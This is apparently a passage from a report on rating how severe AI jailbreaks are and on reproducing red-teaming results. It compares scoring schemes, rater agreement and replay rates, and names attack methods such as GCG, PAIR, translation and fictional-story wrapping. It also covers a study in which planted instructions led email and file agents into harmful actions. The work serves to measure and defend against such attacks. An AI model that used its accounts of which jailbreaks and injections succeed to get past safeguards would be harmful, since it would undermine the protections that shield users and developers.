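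If a researcher spends three months finding such a jailbreak and reports it only to Anthropic, it scores zero for discoverability. If someone then posts the technique online, it gets the full score, and its level may rise even though neither the technique nor the model has changed. The scale therefore rates real-world risk more than it rates the technique.

Anthropic intends the levels to be exponential, with each one several times as serious as the last. If the factor were four, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one. Adding up scores can make sense on a scale like this. If each extra point multiplies the risk by about the same amount, as with earthquake magnitudes, adding points corresponds to multiplying risks. Whether a point has the same effect on every axis is an empirical question. Anthropic presents the scale as an early draft for others to criticise.

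Because the scores are added, a high score on one axis can make up for a low one on another, except when capability gain is zero. A technique that reveals nothing new is rated CJS-0 even if it is public, easy and general. CVSS similarly gives a score of zero to a flaw with no impact.

The rule in step 6 is for dangers that the axes can miss. Anthropic gives three examples: a single output that is severe in itself (such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software), a jailbreak that the developer cannot fix soon, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with other open findings. The fourth finding in the table above is like the first example. It came from a one-off technique that would score low for breadth, so without this rule its level could be far too low.

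### How the same behaviour can drop to zero

Anthropic illustrates the capability-gain axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool that many Java programs use. Attackers could take over a server by getting it to record specially written text. The flaw became public in December 2021 and has the maximum CVSS score of 10.

If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell, when no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been large. The same behaviour from a jailbroken present-day model is rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is zero.

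The CVSS score has not changed in the meantime, because it describes the damage an attacker can do to an unpatched server. CJS describes how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, and that amount shrinks as other tools improve. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had described this problem in February in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). It explains that thresholds for extreme cyber risk are hard to set, partly because a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice.

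A CJS level is therefore incomplete without a date and a list of the tools the rater used as the baseline. It is also a poor measure of a developer's safeguards. Suppose a rater scores a jailbreak of Fable 5 as high, and a competitor then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards. The jailbreak's capability gain falls to about zero and its level falls too, although Fable 5 is as easy to break as before. If a developer's jailbreaks receive lower levels each year, its safeguards may have improved, or other companies may have released more powerful tools.

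If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the finding had no capability gain and would be CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique was. If the officials were right that the technique unlocked dangerous capabilities beyond those of other models, the gain was above zero and the score would also depend on the other three axes. Applying the scale would not have settled the dispute, but it would have given both sides a reason to test which other models produce the same results from the same code. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was such a test, but it covered only the code in Amazon's report.

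### What other scales reward

The Frontier Model Forum has since published its own proposal. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) described it in November as a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble Anthropic's first three axes, so the idea of measuring a jailbreak by the capability it adds has moved from one company's draft to an industry proposal.

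0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, uses a different approach. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* ranks techniques with the formula

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × *BV* + 0.15 × *BM* + 0.3 × *RT* + 0.3 × *FD*).

*BV* is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique breaks, and *BM* is the share of tested models it breaks. *RT* (retargetability) is the share of test subjects it works on, and *FD* (fidelity) is the average quality of the output. In 0DIN's example, a technique breaks models from three of five vendors and seven of ten models in total. It works on two of three subjects, with an average quality of 80%. The score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24) = 6.95.

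JEF mainly measures technique, with some weight on the response, and has no term for capability gain. The standard tests cover methamphetamine, fentanyl, a nerve agent, anthrax and the opening chapter of the first *Harry Potter* book, which the model has to reproduce word for word. All five count equally towards retargetability, so the severity of the topic does not affect the score. This is reasonable for a company that wants to find and pay for the most general techniques, but it means a high JEF score does not imply a high risk.

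JEF and CJS can rank the same two jailbreaks in opposite orders. Suppose 0DIN added a hacking test and tried both jailbreaks on 31 models from five vendors:

| | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
|---|---|---|
| Models it works on | All 31, from all five vendors | One |
| Subjects | All | Hacking only |
| Output quality | 90% | 90% |
| What it gives an attacker | Nothing beyond existing tools | Expert-level exploits that no other tool can produce |
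| JEF score | 9.7 | 3.2 |
| CJS capability gain | 0, so the level is CJS-0 | 4, the maximum |

Jailbreak B gets no points for retargetability, because 0DIN sets that term to zero for a technique that cannot be applied to other subjects. A red team would fix A first if it sorted its findings by JEF, and B first if it sorted them by CJS.

The two scales also treat widespread problems differently. A technique's JEF score goes up if it works against many companies' models. Under CJS, if attackers can get the same help from other models, that is a reason to lower the capability gain. The signatories of the open letter reasoned in the same way as CJS when they defended Fable 5 by saying that other leading models shared the issue. Both approaches are defensible, because JEF rates how much a technique could do across the industry and CJS rates how much one more broken model adds to what attackers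 can already do.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing a broader system called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Resilient Cyber describes version 0.8 as a numerical system, inspired by CVSS, that covers corrupted training data and misaligned agents as well as manipulation of a model. AIVSS focuses first on the risks of AI agents and has incorporated SSVC's decision trees. It is therefore better suited to a company deciding how dangerous a weakness is in its own product, while CJS is more specific about what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities.

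CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, recommends that the government judge jailbreaks on four axes:

- Universality is whether the technique works on a single prompt, many prompts in one domain, or several domains.
- Depth is whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or an agent carrying out a long task.
- Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting content is, with a low rating for capabilities that are already available.
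- Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

Three of these overlap with Anthropic's axes, but depth is a useful addition. CNAS notes that, according to Fable 5's model card, AISI broke the model in single exchanges within hours and extended the jailbreak to agents working over several turns within days. A jailbreak that stops working after one answer is much less useful to someone planning an attack with many steps. Anthropic's breadth axis partly covers depth, since a broader technique is more likely to work at every step, but a broad technique could still fail in long conversations.

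| Scale | What it rates | What raises the score | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | A software flaw | Easy attacks, more control over the system | 0 to 10 |
| CJS | A jailbreak for cyber misuse | More capability than existing tools offer, more tasks, easier use, easier access | CJS-0 to CJS-4 |
| Frontier Model Forum | A jailbreak | Greater capability gain, wider scope, easier deployment | A CVSS-style grade |
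| JEF | A jailbreak technique | More vendors, models and subjects, more detailed output | 0 to 10 |
| AIVSS | An AI vulnerability of any kind | Greater severity, easier exploitation | A numerical score |
| CNAS | A jailbreak incident | Wider universality, greater depth, more dangerous content, wider diffusion | A judgement on four axes |

### Who assigns the score

The score also depends on who assigns it. Gleave and co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute how severe they are and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. A company has reason to prefer a low rating, especially if a high one could lead a government to suspend its product. Outside researchers may have the opposite incentive if they earn money or attention from serious findings.

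Anthropic's rule against lowering a level protects against only part of this problem. Whoever scores the four axes also sets the minimum level, and a zero for capability gain ends the process before anyone considers the rest. In the Fable 5 dispute, the model's developer chose which other models to compare it with. Its conclusion about the outputs in Amazon's report was probably right, since the security experts who defended it made similar points, but a government would have good reason to want an independent comparison.

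Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it applies to will lack credibility, and suggests OWASP's AIVSS project as the most natural host. But Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have representatives among the founders. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations of it, and test it on models from across the industry. Those tests would provide much of the evidence needed to score capability gain, and neither the developer nor the person who reported the jailbreak would control the result.

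## How severity scores mislead

Two scorers with no stake in the result can still give the same finding different severity scores. Even when scorers agree, people misuse the scores by adding them up, averaging them, or comparing them across years and companies.

### How far raters agree

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two raters give the same score. But some of those matches are luck, and the measure treats a near miss as harshly as a wide one. Weighted kappa deals with both problems. It corrects for chance, like the kappa described earlier, and gives partial credit for near misses. In the common quadratic version, a gap of two levels counts as four times as bad as a gap of one. Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of raters:

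α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha, which adjusts agreement for chance, can be low even when raters usually agree. Suppose two people rate 100 responses as mild or severe and agree on 90. If they agree that 45 are mild and 45 are severe, alpha is 0.8. If they agree that all 90 are mild, and each rates a different five of the remaining responses as severe, alpha is about −0.05. It is so low in the second case because two people who each rated 95% of responses as mild at random would also agree about 90% of the time.

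Some of the best evidence on disagreement between scorers comes from software security. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who had used CVSS at work for an average of 6.5 years and had each of them score four flaws. The hardest question was about scope, meaning whether a flaw can affect systems beyond the one that contains it. For all five flaws where the study examined this question, about 60% said no and 40% said yes, which is barely better than chance.

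Participants also disagreed about stored cross-site scripting, where a web page runs an attacker's code for everyone who visits. Only 58% said that the attack needs some action by the victim. The official CVSS examples count visiting the page as such an action. A typical flaw of this kind scores 6.1 (medium) if the visit counts and 7.2 (high) if it doesn't.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them put at least one in a different severity category. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed category. People with more years of CVSS experience were no more accurate, but those who used the official documents while scoring did better.

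Organisations also disagree about severity. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared CVSS scores from the US National Vulnerability Database with scores from software vendors and others. The scores differed for 61% of the 43,997 flaws that both had scored. Agreement seems to have improved since 2025. The share of organisations that typically differed from the database on at least one question fell from 48% to 16%, perhaps because organisations now describe flaws in more detail. But this measure assumes agreement when the database hasn't scored a flaw, so part of the fall could come from the database scoring fewer flaws.

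Red-teaming transcripts are hard to rate consistently. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), three reviewers and the attack's author rated the success of each of 1,000 attacks on a five-point scale. Their agreement was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement among multiple raters. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no, and to 0.55 when they also excluded the attack author's ratings. Fleiss's kappa treats ratings one point apart as full disagreement, which probably explains part of the low figure on the five-point scale.

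Later work found better agreement. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, had 17 trained people rate 2,904 responses from four models on a five-point harm scale with a written definition for each level. Alpha was about 0.80. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, added four newer models, for a total of 82,256 ratings. Agreement varied widely by model, and so did the statistics:

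| Model | Identical ratings | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Pixtral 12B | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 64% | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 0.28 | 0.93 |

Gwet's AC2 also corrects for chance but is less distorted by lopsided ratings. Raters gave identical scores more often for Claude than for Pixtral, yet Claude's alpha is far lower. Ford and colleagues suggest that some models' outputs are inherently ambiguous. A simpler explanation for Claude is that nearly all its ratings were at the bottom of the scale, as in the example where both people call almost everything mild. An agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the ratings were spread.

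When Ford and colleagues' raters disagreed, they were usually only one level apart, and there were almost no extreme mismatches. Agreement also depends on the question. *Rating the Raters* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.81 when people rated hateful comments on respect, but 0.55 when they rated whether a comment was dehumanising.

### Ranks are not distances

Severity levels are ranks. Level 4 is worse than level 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Adding or averaging levels assumes that every step is the same size, and the result can depend entirely on that assumption. Suppose two red teams each report four findings:

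| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of the findings | 4, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Sum of levels | 7 | 8 |
| Average level | 1.75 | 2 |
| Total if each level is five times as bad as the one below | 640 | 100 |

CJS levels are meant to be exponential, so averaging them is misleading. Team A has one finding at level 4 and three at level 1, while Team B has four at level 2. If each level is five times as bad as the one below, Team A's total is 5⁴ + 3 × 5 = 640 and Team B's is 4 × 5² = 100, even though Team B's findings look slightly worse by the sum or average of their levels. In general, if each level is *r* times as bad as the last, the totals are *r*⁴ + 3*r* and 4*r*², and Team A's is larger whenever *r* is above about 1.3.

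Reporting only the most severe finding avoids adding up scores, but it ignores how many other findings there are. Suppose one team has a single finding at level 4 and another has 30 at level 3. The first team has the higher maximum, but if each level scores five times the one below, the second has the higher total, 3,750 to 625. The maximum also tends to rise with the amount of testing, and a single inflated rating can determine it.

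Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents read while handling email, calendars and files, and graded what the agents did from L0 (no harm) to L6. An L4 action affects another person or shared data, an L5 action gives someone new access, and L6 is a chain of increasingly harmful actions.

One defence marks off untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. With GPT-4o mini, it reduced the attack success rate from 48% to 40%. Out of 50 runs, the number reaching L4 or higher fell from 31 to 27, but the number reaching L5 or higher rose from one to three. Counting only runs at L4 or higher, the defence reduced total harm if each level is less than twice as bad as the one below, and increased it if more than twice. Owiredu-Ashley concludes that the attacks that got through became more dangerous, but a rise from one run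 to three could easily be chance.

Turning severity levels into a yes-or-no verdict can still mislead, because someone has to choose the cutoff. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), which reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and compared eight ways of judging harm, found that the choice of evaluator and cutoff could change which model looked more robust.

Van Doren and Ford's paper gives attack success rates of about 62% for Pixtral 12B and 11% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, so Pixtral's rate is about six times Claude's. The follow-up by Ford and colleagues gives 63% to 72% for Pixtral and less than 3% for Claude, which makes Pixtral's rate more than 20 times Claude's. Both papers describe the same prompts and the same number of ratings for these models, so the results probably differ because the papers used different methods to combine the ratings into verdicts.

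Even agreement statistics can depend on assumed distances between answers. Wunder and colleagues measured agreement with a coefficient that treats the answers to each CVSS question as equally spaced. The coefficient was 0.33 when 70% of people said an attack came over the network and 30% said it was local, but 0.75 when about 60% said network and nearly 30% said adjacent network. The second value was higher mainly because "adjacent" is next to "network" on the list, while "local" is two places away.

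### Scores from different dates

A jailbreak's CJS level falls when public tools catch up with what it provides, as in the Log4Shell example. A developer's worst jailbreak can therefore score lower than an earlier one even though it is more serious when both are measured against the same tools. Suppose the worst jailbreak is CJS-3 in spring and CJS-2 in autumn. If someone scored the spring jailbreak again using the tools available in autumn as the baseline, it might be only CJS-1, one level below the autumn jailbreak.

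Scoring findings against a current baseline is right for deciding what to fix today, but comparing severity over time requires scoring every finding against the same baseline. Red teams should therefore keep enough detail about old findings to rescore them.

Severity ratings can also affect counts. Anthropic classes finding vulnerabilities with Fable 5 as high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find the same ones, and as low-risk if they can. A red team that counts only high-risk responses would report fewer successes after a competitor releases a better model, even if Fable 5 behaves the same.

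### Scorers with something to gain

AI companies usually grade the jailbreaks that outsiders report to them. Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a researcher who has reported jailbreaks, write that companies often use unpublished criteria. They also point out that companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to play down successful attacks. Both have an interest too, because they find jailbreaks and want companies to take them seriously. Their evidence is mostly personal experience, since outsiders rarely see enough grades to compare them.

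Software vendors also publicly score flaws in their own products. Zhang and colleagues found that the odds of a score differing from the national database's were about 1.9 times as high for vendors as for other scorers. They say that when vendors differ, they tend to score about 1.2 points higher, the opposite of what self-interest would suggest. But that difference is relative to other kinds of scorer, who score about 1.5 points below the database in the same regression, so vendors' scores are close to the database's on average.

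This is mildly reassuring about vendors, but it may not apply to AI companies. Anyone can compare a vendor's public score with the database's, but outsiders can't check the scores of a company that grades jailbreaks privately.

People who find flaws may have an incentive to overstate their severity. Bug bounty platforms, which pay researchers for reports, disagreed with the database unusually often about whether a flaw lets attackers alter data or shut down a system. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers may emphasise effects that qualify for a reward. This is plausible, but the data include only four platforms, and the platforms' overall scores were not significantly higher than those from other scorers.

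Scores often differ for legitimate reasons. A company that distributes Linux may rightly give a flaw a lower score than the original developers do, because its version blocks the attack by default. Vendors also know details about their products that the database's analysts can't see.

### Do rough scores still help to sort repairs?

People usually defend severity scores by saying that a security team with hundreds of findings needs some way to decide what to fix first. About 85% of Wunder and colleagues' participants thought CVSS was inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful.

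*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) provides a test of this defence, using 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed over four months in 2024. Attackers are known to have exploited 13 of them. Twelve of the 13 had CVSS scores of 7 or higher, but so did more than half of all 600. A team that fixed everything scoring 7 or higher would therefore have fixed less than twice as many exploited flaws as a team that fixed the same number at random would have, on average. The scores were little help in narrowing the list further, because so many flaws were tied that a team asking for the top 20 would have got 198.

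One reason severity scores mislead is that a basic CVSS score leaves out how likely an attack is. If each severity level has five times the weight of the level below it, a level-4 flaw has a weight of 625 and a level-2 flaw has a weight of 25. If the chance of an attack is one in 10,000 for the level-4 flaw and one in ten for the level-2 flaw, the expected harm (weight times chance) is about 0.06 for the level-4 flaw and 2.5 for the level-2 flaw, so the less severe flaw should come first.

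EPSS, the exploitation forecast described earlier, is meant to supply this information. It did poorly in the same study, giving nine of the 13 exploited flaws less than a 10% chance of exploitation and having no score yet for three others. Koscinski and colleagues also checked 1,226 flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Fewer than 20% had ever received an EPSS score of 50% or more before they were added to the list.

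50% is a harsh standard for EPSS because exploitation is rare. A good forecast could stay well below 50% for almost every flaw and still rank the dangerous ones near the top. Resilient Cyber reports that teams using EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work that teams using CVSS need. Still, EPSS marks too few flaws as urgent, while CVSS marks too many. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes earlier studies that found the two systems complementary and advised against relying on either alone.

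Rough scores can separate trivial findings from serious ones, but they are poor at ordering findings of similar severity. They are even less reliable for comparing companies. A strict rater who scores everything in a team's queue doesn't change the order of repairs much, but if that rater scores one company's findings and a lenient rater scores another's, the first company will look worse.

### What would make the scores more useful

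The easiest improvement is to publish the score on each axis as well as the total. This doesn't make raters agree, but it shows where they disagree. Zhang and colleagues could trace disagreements to particular questions because CVSS scores come with the answers used to calculate them. For a jailbreak, readers could also update the capability-gain score when public tools improve.

In blind double rating, two people score each finding separately, without knowing whose model it came from. This shows how much a score depends on who gave it and limits the influence of anyone with an interest in the result. But two raters can make the same mistake. Owiredu-Ashley had three AI models grade the agents' actions. The models agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.91, yet all three rated every L6 chain as L4. Their ratings reflected the worst single action but not the escalation of harm.

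Anchored examples, which show raters a typical finding at each level, can help when the rules are unclear. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment system for AI agents, had eight people score threats with AIVSS after two practice examples. Pairs of raters arrived at the same severity band 92% of the time, and 111 of 120 ratings matched the original rater's band. However, the study had no comparison group without the practice examples, and the raters answered 21 specific questions about each threat instead of choosing a band directly, which may have helped more than the examples did.

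Publishing the number of findings at each level is better than publishing an average, and it sometimes lets readers compare systems without choosing weights. If one system has at least as many findings as another at or above every level, and more at or above at least one, it is worse under any weights that rise with severity. The comparison between Teams A and B does depend on the weights, because Team B has more findings at level 2 or above (four against one) but Team A has more at level 3 or above (one against none).

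Ford and colleagues fitted a statistical model that treats the ratings as ordered categories, without assuming that the gaps between them are equal. The model also accounts for differences in how strict raters are and how likely prompts are to get harmful responses.

Likelihood estimates would probably help most with deciding what to fix, but they are the hardest to produce for jailbreaks. EPSS bases its estimates on records of past attacks on software, and no comparable public record exists for jailbreaks. The CJS scores for ease of weaponization and discoverability are rough substitutes that depend on a rater's judgement. Until better data exist, red teams should report likelihood separately from harm, so that readers can change one without redoing the other.

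## What it means to reproduce a red-teaming result

When a red team reports that an attack works on a chatbot, a second team can check the claim by sending the same attack again, repeating the whole campaign, or trying its own attacks. People call all three reproduction, but a result can pass one check and fail another.

### Three levels of reproduction

- **Replay:** a team sends the same attack to the same target system, and it works again.
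- **Rerun:** a team repeats the campaign with the same method, attacker goals, budget and judge, and gets similar numbers.
- **Independent confirmation:** a team uses different attacks and a different judge, and reaches the same conclusion, for instance that one model is easier to break than another.

A red-teaming campaign's success rate can be reproducible even when some of its individual successes are not. In a hypothetical campaign with 100 attacker goals and one attack prompt for each, ten of the prompts work every time, 20 work half the time and 70 never work. The first run gives about 20 successes, from the ten reliable prompts and about ten of the unreliable ones. If the team replays those 20, only about 15 work again. But if it reruns the whole campaign, it gets about 20 successes again, because some prompts that failed the first time now work. The total is between 16 and 24 in about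 96% of reruns.

Someone who tries hundreds of ideas may stumble on a prompt that works on every replay, but another team with the same budget may find nothing.

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of reruns. They had AI agents rebuild 30 published jailbreak methods, eight from the paper alone and the rest with help from the original code, and tested each one under settings as close as possible to those in its paper. The new success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but this difference is small partly because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above, and the average gap, ignoring direction, was 5.7 points.

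The agreement between the rebuilt attacks and the published rates is also slightly overstated. When a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short, the agents got another chance to repair it, but they didn't revisit attacks that came out too high. Most of the published rates still held up reasonably well, though a five-point lead for one method over another could easily come from implementation details.

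A team can reproduce a success rate even when the conclusion drawn from it is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open models. Translating requests into less common languages had the highest success rate, 96.0%, when a keyword rule judged the answers. It had the lowest, 2.7%, when a language model scored how specific and convincing each answer was. The researchers read 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Another team using the same keyword rule would probably also get about 96%, but that wouldn't make translation the strongest attack.

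One ranking of attacks reversed when the number of attempts changed. Against the model Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request led one that wraps it in a fictional story by 64% to 32%. When both were limited to five responses per goal, the fictional story led by 66% to 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

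### The replay rate

The replay rate is the share of repeat runs of the same attack, under the same settings, that succeed again. If an attack works in three of ten replays, its replay rate is 30%, but the 95% interval runs from 7% to 65%. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) also uses this exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval for success rates on small sets of prompts. Three or more successes would occur only about 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 7%, as would three or fewer if it were 65%. Ten replays are therefore too few to distinguish an attack that rarely works from one that usually does. With 30 successes in 100 replays, the interval narrows to between 21% and 40%.

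The success that led the team to notice the attack should not count towards the replay rate. Suppose a team tries 1,000 prompts that each have a 1% chance of working. About ten will work. If the team replays each of these prompts ten times, it will see about one success in 100 replays, which gives the correct rate of 1%. Including the ten original successes would give 11 out of 110, or 10%.

A failed replay is weak evidence that a developer has fixed the problem. An attack that works 10% of the time will fail ten times in a row in 35% of cases.

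For attacks that take several messages, the team also has to say what it repeated. It can resend exactly the same messages, but the model's first reply may differ, and the attacker's second message may then make no sense. It can instead let the attacker start over and respond to whatever the model says, which is closer to a small rerun. The two methods can give very different replay rates.

*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) proposes a stricter measure that counts an attack only if the judge calls it harmful on every repeated check. Moving from one check to ten lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points, including a fall from 96% to 80% for PAIR. The drop disappeared when the researchers set the judge to give its most likely verdict each time, so it reflects changes in the judge's verdicts, not attacks failing on replay. The paper nonetheless presents it as evidence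 that jailbreaks don't work consistently. The attack methods stayed in the same order throughout, so their ranking was more reproducible than their success rates.

### Random sampling and unreported settings

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely one. A number called the seed fixes the sequence of random choices.

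Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much temperature and random seed affect refusals. He sent 876 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to four open models at four temperatures, with five seeds at each. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs.

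Many of the mixed results came from differences between refusing and partly helping. If partial help counts as refusal, the average share of requests with mixed results falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. This share also rises with the number of runs, as a *K*-attempt rate does, so it is not comparable between studies with different numbers of runs. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single response at the highest temperature matched the majority label for 90.3% of requests.

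The unstable requests were concentrated in certain subjects. About 89% of copyright requests gave unstable results, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that the models had clearer training on self-harm. If so, results from testing borderline subjects will be harder to replay than results from testing obviously dangerous requests, even against the same model.

Settings that look like technical details can have even larger effects. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable configurations:

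| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's recommended message format | 77% |
| The format in a popular software library | 85% |
| Meta's format, with the model's numbers stored in 8 bits instead of 16 | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

A paper that says only that it tested Llama 3.1 8B with GCG could mean any of these. Beyer and colleagues also found that many papers test a small selection from a public set of requests, sometimes as few as 40, and often don't explain how they chose the requests. A second team may then be unable to rerun the test even if it knows every setting.

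### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

Turning off random sampling removes one cause of variation, but the same request can still get different answers. Computers round the results of calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. When two possible next tokens have almost equal probabilities, a difference this small can change which one the model outputs, and every later token is then generated from different preceding text.

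*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why the order changes between runs. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can affect the order in which it adds numbers. Each batch may give exactly the same result every time, but a user can't control which other requests share it. A fixed seed doesn't help, because it only controls the random choice of tokens.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) finds that answers can change even without batching, when a server handles one request at a time but reuses stored calculations from an earlier request with the same beginning. It also cites a study in which changing only the software that runs the model moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

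In Larsen's experiment, 5% to 12% of requests received more than one label at temperature zero. Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text in all five runs for 73.4% of requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Some labels changed because the judge occasionally gave different verdicts on identical text.

These small numerical differences probably matter most for requests that a model might either refuse or answer. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the differences had a negligible effect on token probabilities close to 0 or 1, but a significant one on probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. If a model is almost certain to begin with a refusal, the rounding errors won't change that.

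A team that runs an open model on its own computers can remove most of this variation. According to *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), earlier work found that local models can give repeatable answers if researchers control the seed, batch size and sampling settings. Teams that send requests to a company's model through its API usually can't control the batch, so they can only measure how much the answers vary.

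Making a test perfectly repeatable can make it less useful. Beyer and colleagues object to testing only at temperature zero, because people normally use chatbots with random sampling. It is better to run the test repeatedly at the settings people use and publish the spread of results.

### When the target system changes

Companies can also change the target system between two tests, sometimes without announcing it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents and APIs of nine AI companies. Seven published safety measurements, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one in the safety report. Anthropic was the only company whose report named an exact version that people could request.

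A company can often replace the model behind a name without changing the name. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases, so two teams could both report testing deepseek-chat but have tested different models.

Exact version names help others reproduce a result, but the system behind a name can still change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheap way to detect such changes. The method is to send the letter "x" and record the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in the reply. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compare averages from two periods and test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

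They checked 189 model services every hour for more than four months. They detected 36 likely changes at six of the ten providers, which ran 147 of the services. The method can detect a single step of further training, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. However, it can't show whether a change affected the model's safety, or even whether it came from the model or the server. It also requires the probabilities, and only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

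Two services can also put different safety filters around the same model. Microsoft's Azure service applies default content filters that OpenAI's own API lacks, according to Abraham and Bucknall, so an attack might work through one service and fail through the other.

Companies can also modify a hidden system prompt without changing the model. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of Grok with a modified system prompt. The 30-point difference that Beyer and colleagues found between having a system prompt and having none suggests how much the prompt can affect results, although most modifications are smaller than removing it.

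Account-level blocking changes the target during the test. Beyer and colleagues note that providers could detect an attacker who sends many similar prompts. If a company responds by restricting the account, the 500th attempt faces stronger defences than the first, and a second team with a new account will get different results. There is little evidence on how often this happens. Companies can also end access. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's API access in July 2025, and that press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Six of the nine companies they examined had terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it.

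A replay may also fail because the developer has fixed the problem. For example, Anthropic trained a classifier to block Amazon's technique for getting around Fable 5's safeguards. If the technique failed now, that would not cast doubt on Amazon's original result. The old model may also eventually become unavailable. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it for another 143 days, which gave teams more time to repeat old tests.

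Good records can distinguish between these explanations:

| Possible reason for a different result | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | Temperature, seeds, every response and the number of replays |
| Variation in the server | Hardware, software, numerical precision, batch size and caching, or repeated runs if these are secret |
| Silent model update | Exact model version, time of each attempt, and a check like the "x" test before and after |
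| Separate safety filter | Filter version, and whether each response came from the model or the filter |
| Hidden system prompt | The full text, or the developer's confirmation that it did not change |
| Different judge | The judge's version and instructions, plus the saved responses so that another judge can score them |
| Account-level blocking | Type of account, warnings, failed requests and the time of any restriction |
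| Fix after disclosure | Dates of the report and the fix, and the replay rate before and after |

Nguyen and colleagues also recommend keeping every prompt and response in order, including failed calls and retries. Outsiders can collect much of this themselves, but only the developer knows when a filter or hidden prompt changed. Hosting companies can make it possible for testers to check for some technical changes. Replicate, which hosts models, identifies each version by a hash, a short code calculated from the version's contents. Changing a single bit changes the hash, so a tester who recorded it can later confirm that the version is identical.

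### When organisations test the same models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models. Each company used its own tests, so the exercise could offer independent confirmation but not a rerun. Because both also relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models, the results describe the models rather than the products people used.

OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. The Claude models were somewhat better at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, though in one jailbreak test they were level with o3 after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automated judge.

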